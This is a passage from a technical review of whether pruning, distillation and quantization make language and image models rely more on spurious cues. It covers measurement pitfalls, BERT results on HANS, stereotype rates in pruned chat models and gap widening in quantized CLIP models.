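A more basic problem is that the aligned and conflicting groups usually contain different items. Du and colleagues compare a standard test set with specially built ones, such as HANS, which has 30,000 synthetic examples for natural language inference. Bouguerra and colleagues compare two sets of photographs. The conflicting items may be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, as with the easy and hard parts of SNLI, and compression may hurt hard items more. None of the measures in the table can rule out this explanation.

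### What random errors would do

A useful baseline is a compressed model that has simply become noisier. Suppose compression replaces a share p of the model's answers with guesses, chosen without regard to the question, and a guess is right with probability g:

new accuracy = (1 − p) × old accuracy + p × g

If a fifth of the answers to a two-option task become coin flips, an accuracy of 90% falls to 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82% and an accuracy of 60% falls to 58%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. The average on the evenly split test falls from 75% to 70%, as it does for the 86/54 version, so one cannot tell from the average whether the model has become noisier or its gap has widened.

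The effect on the relative gap depends on how easy it is to guess right:

| A fifth of answers become guesses | Aligned | Conflicting | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 90% | 60% | 30 points | 33.3% |
| Two options | 82% | 58% | 24 points | 29.3% |
| Four options | 77% | 53% | 24 points | 31.2% |
| Open question, chance near zero | 72% | 48% | 24 points | 33.3% |

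Lucky guesses add the same amount to both groups' accuracy, so they cancel out in the absolute gap, which shrinks by a fifth in every row. The relative gap shrinks in the multiple-choice tasks but stays the same for open questions. Uniform noise therefore gives a bias ratio of exactly 1 for open questions, but in a two-option task a ratio of 1 already suggests that something besides uniform noise is involved.

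Errors that affect all answers equally do not by themselves widen the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy. In a two-option task, a model could score 86% on aligned cases and 54% on conflicting ones if it copied the cue in 8% of cases, guessed at random in 12% and answered the remaining 80% as before. Its aligned accuracy would be 72 + 8 + 6 = 86%, and its conflicting accuracy 48 + 0 + 6 = 54%. Copying the cue gives correct answers on aligned cases, so a stronger shortcut can partly hide the general damage in the average score.

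Noise has the opposite effect on a subgroup that starts below chance. If the model is right on only 30% of the conflicting cases in a two-option task, replacing a random fifth of its answers with random guesses raises that to 34% on average. This gain comes only from guessing, but it may make the compressed model look less dependent on the cue.

A small gap between subgroups can also hide a problem. If accuracy on one subgroup is already at or near chance, it can't fall much further, so the small gap doesn't show that the model is fair or robust. As Du and colleagues removed more of BERT's weights, its bias ratio for natural language inference fell from 1.27 to 1.25, but by then its accuracy on HANS was 52%, close to random guessing, while its accuracy on the standard test could still fall. Wu and colleagues likewise found that differences between groups largely disappeared under the most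 severe compression, because every group had lost almost all of its accuracy.

### Errors that hit weak decisions

In practice, compression errors are uneven, because a small disturbance is more likely to change an answer that the model barely preferred to the alternative. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured this preference as the difference in probability between a model's top two options. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the difference averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One kind of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. This helps explain how accuracy can stay level while many answers change.

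Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, give a formula for choices between two options:

probability of a flip = Φ(−|m| ÷ σ)

Here m is the margin by which the full-precision model prefers one option, σ is the typical size of the error that quantization adds to that margin, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The choice flips about 16% of the time when the margin equals σ, but only 0.1% of the time when it is 3σ. The formula is approximate. It overestimated the number of flips in all 30 combinations of reward model (a model that scores answers) and quantizer in the main experiment, and underestimated it for some chat models used as judges.

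Flips are concentrated at small margins regardless of the exact formula for how the margins change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) found that rounding the weights of a small decision model lowered its margins by a roughly constant amount and added noise, rather than shrinking them in proportion, but the flips were still concentrated at small margins.

A wider gap is therefore weaker evidence of a stronger shortcut. On cue-conflicting cases, the cue pulls against the evidence, so the model may get many of them right by only a small margin. Suppose those right answers have a margin of σ and all other answers, aligned or conflicting, have a margin of 3σ. By the formula, conflicting accuracy would fall from 60% to about 50%, while aligned accuracy would stay at about 90%. The gap would widen by more than nine points even though the errors were random and did not favour the cue. The model would follow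 the cue more often because its right answers on conflicting cases had small margins, without the cue having gained any weight.

### Response flips

Comparing the two models' answers question by question gives a finer measure than comparing their scores:

response flip rate = questions on which the answer changed ÷ all questions

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) counts flips this way. Dutta and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%, so flip rates from different papers may not be comparable.

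*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out that, under the narrower definition, the flip rate is the sum of the correct answers lost and gained, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them, so opposite changes cancel out in the accuracy score. Shewale and colleagues report a 4-bit reward model that changed 119 of 2,985 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. In the invented example, accuracy on conflicting cases drops from 60% to 54%, which is compatible with any flip rate from 6% to 86%.

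A high flip rate shows that many of the model's decisions have changed, but not that they have moved towards the cue. Some flips have causes other than compression. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) found that restarting the server, grouping requests differently or switching software changed between 0% and 0.92% of decisions in two models.

Researchers need to count answers that switch to the cue's option separately from those that switch away from it. When the cue suggests a wrong answer to a question with four options, uniform guessing would put a third of the new errors on the cue's option. A much larger share would suggest that the model relies more on the cue, unless that option was already its second choice and so the easiest to switch to.

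On tests that allow the answer "unknown", a model may give more stereotyped answers because it favors the stereotype more strongly or because it chooses "unknown" less often. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, a 4-bit version of the model gave stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions 2.86 percentage points more often than the 16-bit version. Almost all of the increase came from choosing "unknown" less often. When the 4-bit version gave an answer other than "unknown", it was no more likely than the 16-bit version to choose the stereotyped one.

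### Adding and removing the cue

The cleanest test uses the same questions with and without the cue, in both the full-precision and the compressed model. This gives four cells and two differences:

cue effect = share choosing the cue's option with the cue present − share choosing that option with the cue absent

change in reliance = cue effect in the compressed model − cue effect in the full-precision model

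*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) used this design to test a training method instead of compression. It measured how much more often GPT-3.5 chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt contained a cue toward that answer than when the same question had no cue. When the cue was a user suggesting the wrong answer, the difference was 23 percentage points before training and 3 points after. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also uses the same question without the cue as its baseline, for six kinds of cue.

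The next table shows the share of questions the invented model answered wrongly in a two-option task where the cue always points to the wrong answer.

| | Cue absent | Cue present | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25% | 40% | 15 points |
| Compressed, cue effect grows | 26% | 46% | 20 points |
| Compressed, cue effect unchanged | 31% | 46% | 15 points |

Both compressed models get 54% of the conflicting cases right. In one of them, almost all of the loss appears only when the cue is present. In the other, accuracy falls just as much without the cue, so the extra errors are no evidence of a stronger shortcut. (Uniform guessing would have reduced the cue effect, just as it reduces the gap, so even an unchanged effect can mean that the errors were uneven.)

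If the same questions appear both with the cue pointing to the right answer and with the cue pointing to a wrong one, the aligned and conflicting groups contain the same questions. This removes the main weakness of the gap measures.

When compression changes the accuracy without the cue, the cue effects before and after compression are measured from different baselines. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of models that judge the work of AI agents, accounts for this by measuring the share of initially correct verdicts that a false cue overturns. If the misleading cue never corrects a mistake, that share in the table would be 20% at full precision, 27% where the cue effect grows and 22% where it is unchanged.

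Adding text to a prompt can change the answer, whatever the text says. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) therefore included neutral changes to its survey questions as a control, and found that these often changed the models' answers too. A result from a single prompt also may not hold when the prompt is reworded. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) tried five wordings of the same task, and in 38 of 50 combinations of model and quantization, the measured changes did not all go in the same direction.

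The test works best for cues that researchers can add without changing the right answer, such as a user's suggestion or a source label. Some cues, such as the word "not", usually change a sentence's meaning when removed. For these, researchers have to write matched pairs that differ only in the cue and how the right answer relates to it, and the pairs are never perfectly matched.

Thin margins can also affect this test. If a question's margin falls from 3σ to σ when the cue is added, random errors will flip 0.1% of such answers without the cue and 16% with it, so the cue effect will grow. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared 4-bit models with copies whose weights carried errors of the same size in a shuffled or random pattern. It also used 8-bit copies to measure how much the results moved when compression was nearly lossless. Applied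 to shortcuts, the comparison with shuffled or random errors would show whether the cue effect grows under any disturbance of that size or only under quantization errors.

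## Do pruned and distilled models rely more on shortcuts?

Experiments with pruning and distillation between 2019 and 2021 led researchers to suspect that compression makes models rely more on shortcuts. Pruned and distilled versions of BERT kept nearly all of their accuracy on standard tests but did much worse on tests built to defeat shortcuts. Researchers later found that pruning can also make BERT rely less on a shortcut, depending on which weights it removes.

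### What pruned image classifiers forget

The first evidence came from image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 classifiers at each level of pruning and compared their most common answer for each test image with that of 30 unpruned classifiers. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and changed the most common answer for about 10% of the test images. Those images were already hard for the unpruned classifiers, which got only about 40% of them right.

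Many of the affected pictures were also ambiguous. Eighty-five people examined a sample of 1,230 pictures and found that 44% of the affected ones required a fine distinction, such as telling a bassinet from a cradle, compared with 9% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected pictures and 9% of the rest. So some of the pictures affected by pruning were close calls, with no shortcut involved.

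The damage also differed between classes. At 90% pruning, accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed significantly more or less than the average. For one kind of 8-bit quantization the number was 119, and Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization harms classes less unevenly. But the quantized classifiers had lost far less accuracy overall than the heavily pruned ones. Pruning 30% of the weights gave the same average accuracy as that 8-bit version, 76.5%, and affected 68 classes. About 50 classes would pass the significance test by chance, so mild pruning caused almost no measurable unevenness.

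Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) studied pruning using the celebrity photographs in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The table shows how often the classifier made each kind of error, with the rates after pruning calculated from the published relative increases.

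| Error | Gender cue | Before | After | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond man called not blond | Conflicting | 62.7% | 67.9% | 8% |
| Blond woman called not blond | Aligned | 19.1% | 26.8% | 40% |
| Other man called blond | Aligned | 0.9% | 1.4% | 50% |
| Other woman called blond | Conflicting | 4.1% | 4.4% | 6% |

The 50% rise for men became the best-known result, and Hooker and colleagues link it to the rarity of blond men in the training pictures. However, a stronger gender shortcut would make the classifier call women blond more often and men blond less often, so errors would rise in the two conflicting rows and fall in the two aligned ones. Errors rose in all four rows, with the largest relative rises in the aligned ones. Mostly, the pruned classifier had become worse at recognising blond hair. The one sign of a stronger shortcut is that it kept 86% of its correct answers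 for blond men and about 90% for blond women.

### Why pruning harms groups unequally

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derived an upper limit on the harm to a group. They measured harm by the group's loss, the error score that training tries to minimise:

increase in a group's loss ≤ slope × D + ½ × curvature × D² + smaller terms

D is the distance between the weights before and after pruning. The slope (the size of the gradient) measures how quickly the group's loss changes when the weights start to move. The curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) measures how quickly that slope can increase.

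The loss tends to have a steeper slope for small groups than for large ones. Training settles where the average loss is flat, so the groups' slopes, weighted by group size, have to cancel out. If one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, the small group's slope must be nine times as steep as the large group's, so the same change in the model's weights can raise the small group's loss more.

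Curvature tends to be high for groups the model is unsure about, so decisions with thin margins are again the most fragile. Part of the curvature depends on p × (1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of two answers. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and less than 0.05 when p is 0.95.

In one experiment with a network that classified faces by ethnicity, accuracy on the smallest group (7% of the data) dropped sharply as pruning increased, while accuracy on the largest group (42%) held steady and even rose. But in a smaller network from the same study, the gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed from 17.9 points at 30% pruning to 13.4 points at 90%.

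The formula is consistent with both results because it only sets an upper limit on the harm. A group with a steep slope can even benefit if the weights happen to move in the right direction. A network that fits nearly all of its training examples, as BERT did on MultiNLI, has a slope close to zero for every group, so the first term explains little. The formula also has no term for cues. It implies that any change to the weights, including rounding, puts small or uncertain groups at risk.

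### BERT and the word-overlap shortcut

Du and colleagues extended the question to language models. They fine-tuned (further trained) BERT on three tasks. For each task, they used a standard test and at least one test designed to make a known shortcut fail.

- In MNLI (another name for MultiNLI), a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words usually follows from it. HANS breaks this link with pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor". The overlap cue is right for half of the HANS pairs and wrong for the other half.
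- In FEVER, a model can often judge a claim by its wording alone. The "symmetric" tests pair claims and evidence so that the wording gives nothing away.
- In QQP, the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, and shared words suggest that they do. PAWS includes pairs such as "How is Perth better than Melbourne?" and the same question with the cities swapped.

During fine-tuning, the researchers gradually removed the smallest weights until they had removed a target share of all weights, called the sparsity. They also fine-tuned two distilled models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, and two models of the same size that had no teacher. One was the first six layers of BERT, and the other was a six-layer model that had its own pretraining. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

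| Model | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric, first version | QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109 million weights | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 | 90.9 | 48.9 |
| 20% sparsity | 84.4 | 55.5 | 86.5 | 57.0 | 90.7 | 47.2 |
| 40% sparsity | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 90.5 | 46.6 |
| 60% sparsity | 83.4 | 52.8 | 86.3 | 56.9 | 90.2 | 45.9 |
| 70% sparsity | 81.8 | 52.2 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 89.5 | 45.4 |
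| DistilBERT, 66 million | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| MiniLM, 66 million | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 | 89.9 | 46.8 |
| First six layers, 66 million | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 | 90.0 | 46.0 |
| Six layers, own pretraining, 66 million | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 | 90.0 | 46.4 |

At 60% sparsity, the pruned BERT model lost 0.8 points on MNLI and 7.0 on HANS, where chance is 50%. Uniform noise cannot explain this difference, because the model kept 98% of BERT's margin over chance on MNLI but only 29% on HANS. More than half of the HANS loss appeared by 20% sparsity, when the MNLI score was slightly higher than before pruning. Removing 28 of the 144 attention heads had a similar effect, with HANS scores between 53.7% and 55.5% and almost no change on MNLI.

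A model can score near 50% on HANS either by guessing or by always following the overlap cue, though, since the cue gives the right answer on every aligned pair and the wrong one on every conflicting pair. Telling these apart requires separate scores for the aligned and conflicting halves.

Du and colleagues also compared accuracy on easy MNLI items, which a classifier can answer from the hypothesis alone, with accuracy on hard ones. The gap was 16.1 points at 40% sparsity and 22.7 points at 85%. This is consistent with a stronger shortcut, but both models were pruned, and the standard score had already dropped noticeably at 85% sparsity. Any damage to a model may reduce accuracy on hard items first.

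HANS scores also vary widely by chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the same data. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on HANS items with the subject and object swapped, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. An average of three runs is therefore an unreliable baseline, and every compressed model in the table is compared with it. If the three runs of the intact model happened to score high, all the compressed models would look worse than they are. But HANS accuracy fell with each increase in pruning, and results on the other two tasks, which have their own baselines, support the same conclusion.

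The same-size controls weaken the evidence that distillation itself makes models rely more on shortcuts. The distilled models lost 8.6 and 8.4 points on HANS, and the controls, which had no teacher, lost 8.2 and 7.6. These differences are too small to show much, and on PAWS the distilled models did slightly better than the controls. Most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning a smaller network. Du and colleagues, however, conclude that compression plays a significant role beyond small size.

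### Can a shortcut grow without retraining?

All of these models were still being trained while they were small or being pruned. Their remaining weights adjusted to training data full of cues, so a model that had lost the capacity for careful comparison could learn to count shared words instead. A model quantized after training can't learn a shortcut this way. The BERT results would apply more readily to quantized models if pruning could strengthen a shortcut even when the remaining weights stay fixed.

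Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found that pruning can make a model rely more on shortcuts. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, froze its weights, and searched for attention heads they could remove while keeping the model's predictions on ordinary items close to the original. They ran the search 12 times from different random starting points. With half of the heads removed, all 12 pruned models scored within three points of the full model on MNLI. But on one type of HANS item where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, the full model scored 33.0% and the pruned models ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, so some had come to rely more on the shortcut and others less.

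With 70% removed, nearly all the versions behaved like a pure word-overlap rule on the conflicting items, although they still scored about 75% on the standard test. Random errors would have moved accuracy on the conflicting items towards 50%, but it fell far below that. This difference is visible only when the HANS scores are reported separately, not in an overall score.

This happens because of how BERT learned the task. Nine attention heads that formed early in training survived in every pruned version, and four of them mainly connect words that appear in both sentences. BERT later learned to handle the exceptions with other heads that build on the output of these nine. Pruning for average performance keeps the early heads and removes the later ones, which matter for few ordinary items.

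Removing the attention heads that detect word overlap cannot fix the shortcut, because the heads that handle exceptions also use the overlap information. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed three overlap-detecting heads from the full model, accuracy on items with swapped subject and object fell from 86.7% to 3.6%, while MNLI accuracy fell by only 2.9 points.

This experiment shows that a shortcut can grow without any change to the weights. It only partly imitates quantization, because the search used the task's training data to choose which heads to keep, which is a form of learning. Quantization slightly changes every weight and removes no heads. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but urge caution about models with 7 billion weights or more.

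Other pruning experiments on BERT had the opposite result. In *A Win-win Deal*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022) removed individual weights instead of whole heads, and standard pruning slightly improved the scores on HANS and PAWS. The improvement held up to about 70% sparsity, with the pruned models keeping at least 95% of the standard score. This is possibly because they had more training than the unpruned model, and Du and colleagues note that longer training can help on such tests. At higher sparsity, the PAWS score sometimes jumped while the standard score fell sharply. Liu and colleagues discount those jumps because even random guessing can beat a biased model on PAWS.

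They also used HANS-style examples to choose which weights to remove, and left the rest unchanged. The resulting models, at 20% to 70% sparsity, scored nearly 100% on HANS and stayed close to full BERT on MNLI. So a biased BERT already contains most of what it needs to resist the overlap cue, and the effect of pruning depends heavily on the examples that guide it.

### Does a smaller model use more shortcuts?

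Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that larger models resisted spurious cues less well, the opposite of what we would expect if lost capacity explained these failures. They trained image models of increasing width on the celebrity photographs. The narrowest model misclassified 25.6% of its worst subgroup and the widest more than 60%, although average accuracy improved with size.

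These models had an unusual training objective that gave each subgroup equal total weight, however few examples it had. Each blond man therefore counts heavily in the loss, so a small model cannot reach a low loss by following the gender cue. A large model can follow the cue for most pictures and memorise the few blond men in the training set, which does not help it classify new ones. Simulations supported this account. The harm from size disappeared when the researchers made the groups equal or removed the spurious cue from the data.

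In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the depth and width of several image models and BERT under ordinary training, in which each example counts equally. Larger models were never clearly less accurate on the worst subgroup. When the models were pretrained, larger ones did better on that subgroup in MultiNLI and in pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds. Size made little difference for models trained from scratch.

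The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Sagawa and colleagues also report that, under ordinary training, models of every size do badly on the worst subgroup. Rare exceptions then add so little to the average training loss that even a small model can get them wrong and keep the loss low, so small size no longer prevents reliance on the cue. Pretraining gives larger models an additional advantage, perhaps because they have already learned more of what is needed to solve the task properly.

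Pham and colleagues' study is the closer comparison because most language models have had extensive pretraining. Its results fit the weak HANS scores of the small BERT models. But the study compared models that learned the task at different sizes. A quantized model learned at full size and still has all its weights, so using fewer bits does not make it a smaller model in this sense.

### Pruned chat models and stereotypes

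Recent work studies chat models rather than BERT, and social stereotypes rather than word overlap. In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three finished models without retraining them and tested them on 12,148 ambiguous questions from BBQ, a test of social bias. Each question offers a stereotyped answer, the opposite answer and "unknown", which is correct because the text does not contain the answer.

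The study compared three ways of choosing which weights to remove: at random, by size, and by Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input. Random pruning destroyed the models' ability to produce language, while Wanda preserved it much better. When Wanda removed half of Mistral-7B's weights, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 3.5%, but its share of stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 52%. Guessing among the three options would give 33%, so the pruned model was clearly favoring stereotypes. With half their weights removed, the other two models gave stereotyped answers about as often as before.

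At 70% sparsity, the share rose in all three models. The published rates of stereotyped and "unknown" answers make it possible to work out the rest:

| Model | "Unknown", before → after | Stereotyped, before → after | Opposite, before → after | Stereotyped share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% → 34% | 7% → 33% | 1% → 33% | 92% → 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 11% → 33% | 71% → 55% |
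| Phi-3.5-mini | 80% → 27% | 15% → 38% | 5% → 35% | 74% → 52% |

(Some totals don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) The pruned models answered far more questions that they should have declined. When they answered, they chose the stereotype only slightly more often than its opposite, whereas the original models chose it much more often. Rath and Maliakkal's figures at this sparsity look more like the result of guessing, although they suggest that a pruned model falls back on the strongest association from its training.

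They also report that, after this pruning, 47% to 59% of the questions that had never drawn a stereotyped answer drew at least one across five attempts. A model that chose independently at random among the three options on each attempt would give at least one stereotyped answer on 87% of questions. The reported figure shows how much behaviour changed, but it is weak evidence of a new preference for stereotypes. The strongest evidence is still Mistral's score at 50% sparsity, though that score alone does not show whether the preference grew or the model only chose "unknown" less often.

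Other researchers are trying to build fairness into pruning. In 2026, *Debias-SparseGPT* proposed a bias-aware pruning method, and *Fairness Pruning* proposed a way to locate demographic bias inside a model's layers.

Rath and Maliakkal think Wanda discards the weights a model needs to withhold judgement, because those weights look unimportant on ordinary text. Wanda measured the inputs to each weight on 128 samples of web text, which probably contained few questions whose correct answer is "unknown". The explanation is plausible but untested, since the study used no other calibration text. GPTQ and AWQ also depend on calibration samples, though they delete no weights.

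## Does quantization strengthen reliance on spurious cues?

In the most direct test so far, Bouguerra and colleagues found that quantization widened the gap between cue-aligned and cue-conflicting cases in models that match pictures to text. The effect was small at 8 bits and large at 4 bits, and one method avoided it at 8 and 6 bits. These are not generative language models, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. Two studies from 2026 come closer to a direct test on language models, and both found signs of a similar effect at 4 bits in models with about 7 billion weights or fewer.

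### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP. One part turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for labels such as "a photo of a wolf". The model then picks the label whose list is most similar to the picture's. Bouguerra and colleagues applied 16 quantization methods to ten such models. Eight of the methods work on the finished model, and the other eight train it a little further on 1,000 captioned pictures so it adapts to the rounding. Varying the precision, training data and random seed brought the total to about 8,600 quantized models. The researchers simulated the rounding in software because current chips do not support all the number formats used.

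They tested for shortcuts with CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals against usual and unusual backgrounds. The table gives the change in the relative gap between the two kinds of photograph, in percentage points.

| Method | W8A8 | W6A8 | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple post-training quantization | +2.6 | +2.8 | +12.5 |
| Training with rounding | +1.6 | +2.1 | +9.1 |
| Rotation with learned step sizes | −0.1 | +0.2 | +4.0 |

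All the changes are statistically significant except those for rotation at 8 and 6 bits. (The paper's running text gives slightly different values for two of the cells.)

Uniform noise would hardly change the relative gap in a task with many possible labels, so the errors must have been spread unevenly across the images. But that may be because the model chose between labels by a narrower margin when animals appeared on unusual backgrounds.

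The 4-bit models had also lost a lot of accuracy on ordinary photographs. The paper does not give the accuracies behind the table, but its two measures of the gap allow a rough estimate. By their definitions, the change in the relative gap divided by the added vulnerability equals the original model's accuracy on unusual backgrounds divided by the quantized model's accuracy on usual ones. For simple quantization, the added vulnerability was 3.0 points at 8 bits and 10.3 at 4 bits, so the ratio rises from about 0.87 to 1.21. The original model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the quantized models' accuracy on usual backgrounds must have been nearly 30% lower at 4 bits than at 8. (The published figures are averages over many models, for which this calculation is only approximate.)

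The 12.5-point increase therefore comes from models whose overall performance is badly degraded. The 2.6 points at 8 bits are a better guide to how quantization affects a model that still works well.

### Gains in noise robustness and calibration

The same study found that quantization improved robustness to artificial corruption, such as added noise, blur and changes in brightness, by an average of 8.9% among 8-bit models that had lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary pictures. Robustness to natural changes, such as sketches in place of photographs, became slightly worse.

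Quantization had mixed effects on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of the 8-bit evaluations. Methods with further training reduced the average calibration error by 5%, but quantizing the text part without such training nearly doubled the error.

Bouguerra and colleagues also adjusted a single number that scales the quantized models' confidence. The fully quantized models then had an average calibration error of 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models. But the original models kept the scale from their first training, so much of this improvement may come from the adjustment rather than quantization.

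Language models that write code showed a weaker gain in robustness. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) compared 12 such models before and after quantization, using prompts with altered characters, words or sentences. The quantized version was more robust in 52% of the comparisons and the original in 43%.

### Why rounding could favour a strong cue

Bouguerra and colleagues propose one mechanism for both the gain in noise robustness and the wider gap. They used singular value decomposition to re-express the numbers with which a model represents each picture as components. The first component is the direction in which the representations of different pictures vary most, and each later component is the direction of most remaining variation.

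Rounding adds an error of roughly similar size to every component. What differs is the strength of the signal that the error has to compete with:

signal-to-noise ratio in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(variance of the component ÷ variance of the rounding error in it)

This ratio fell steadily from the strongest components to the weakest. The strong components tend to carry coarse features, such as overall shape, and the weak ones carry fine detail. Once rounding error obscures the detail, the model has to rely on the coarse features. This helps with noisy pictures, because the noise mostly affects detail that the model no longer uses, but it hurts when the coarse feature is a misleading background and the detail identifies the animal.

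A toy model that separates wolves from huskies makes this concrete. It stores two numbers for each picture. The background is 7 for snow and −7 for grass, and the shape of the face is 0.4 for a wolf and −0.4 for a husky. The model computes

score = background + 20 × face

and answers "wolf" if the score is positive. The face is a weak signal but a valid one, and the model gives it just enough weight to overrule the background. With 4 bits, the quantization step is 7 ÷ 7 = 1, so the face value rounds to zero. With 8 bits, the step is 7 ÷ 127, or about 0.055, and the face value survives as 0.39.

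| Picture | Background cue | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Aligned | 15.0 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Husky on grass | Aligned | −15.0 | −14.7 | −7.0 |
| Wolf on grass | Conflicting | 1.0 | 0.7 | −7.0 (wrong) |
| Husky on snow | Conflicting | −1.0 | −0.7 | 7.0 (wrong) |

At 4 bits, the toy model classifies pictures by snow alone. It still gets every aligned picture right, but it now gets every conflicting one wrong.

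Real models spread each feature over many numbers, so rounding usually adds noise to a weak feature instead of erasing it. With a step of 1, the typical rounding error is about 0.29. If the face value carried a random error of that size, the score would typically be off by about 5.8, and the model would get about 57% of the conflicting pictures right and more than 99% of the aligned ones.

In this more realistic version, the gap widens only because the margins on conflicting pictures are small. A model that has lost the weak feature altogether follows the cue on nearly every conflicting picture, while a model with a noisy feature scores close to chance. Distinguishing the two requires the accuracies as well as the published gaps.

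The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect. Bouguerra and colleagues analysed the components on ordinary ImageNet pictures, not on the animals with unusual backgrounds. In one CLIP model, the eight strongest components alone classified pictures better after quantization than before, while components beyond the first 64 did worse. This supports the claim that information moves towards the strong components, but does not show whether the information in them is about animals or backgrounds.

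The mechanism doesn't require the strong feature to be the spurious one. If the toy model's background were the faint signal and the face the strong one, rounding would remove the shortcut. In a similar case from the study, quantization made ConvNeXt, a convolutional image model, 33% better at using its confidence to separate familiar from unfamiliar pictures. The researchers attribute this to the loss of fine texture, which they call a "textural shortcut".

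### Rotation before rounding

If rounding error obscures the weak components, a smaller quantization step should protect them. Multiplying the activations by a rotation matrix before rounding spreads each large value over many positions, which makes the step smaller. The weights include the inverse rotation, so the output would be unchanged without rounding.

Quantizing the values 8, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4 to 4 bits gives a step of 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.14, so the three small values become zero. Rotating the values first can turn them into 4.2, 3.4, 4.2 and 4.2. The step is then 4.2 ÷ 7, or 0.6, and only the 3.4 changes, to 3.6. Rotating back gives 8.1, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.3. The large value is slightly off, but the small ones remain nonzero and have the right signs.

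The method in the table's last row combines rotation with step sizes that the model learns from the captioned pictures. In the study's tests, it never lost more than 5% of a model's accuracy. Simple quantization lost more than that in 62.0% of the tests, and rotation without further training did in 5.6%.

The method that widened the gap least also did the least general damage, so rotation may protect against shortcuts only because it makes all errors smaller. That would still be a good reason to use it, but rotation would not be a specific remedy for shortcuts. The table has no row for rotation alone, so the contribution of the learned step sizes is unknown.

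### When the shortcut is in the weak components

An experiment on language models seems to suggest the opposite. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, an ICML workshop paper, Sun and Troitskii (2026) reduced reliance on shortcuts by removing only weak components. They fine-tuned three models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on four tasks with known cues. In MNLI, FEVER and QQP, the cue is overlapping text. In CivilComments, a set of online comments, the cue is the mention of identity groups, which often occurs in toxic comments.

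For every weight matrix, they subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it:

update = fine-tuned weights − original weights

They split this update into components ordered by size, kept only the largest, and added those back to the original weights. No retraining followed. In all 12 combinations of model and task, some cut-off reduced the gap between the majority and minority groups while costing less than two points of accuracy. The reductions ranged from 23% to 68%, with the largest on CivilComments, and the best cut-offs kept 5% to 20% of the components. (The abstract speaks of a fivefold reduction, but 68% is only about threefold.)

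Keeping the smallest components or a random selection did not work as well on CivilComments, and neither did LoRA, which restricts the fine-tuning update to a small number of components from the start. So the order of the components seems to matter. Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning puts broadly useful patterns in the large components and weaker regularities, including shortcuts, in the small ones.

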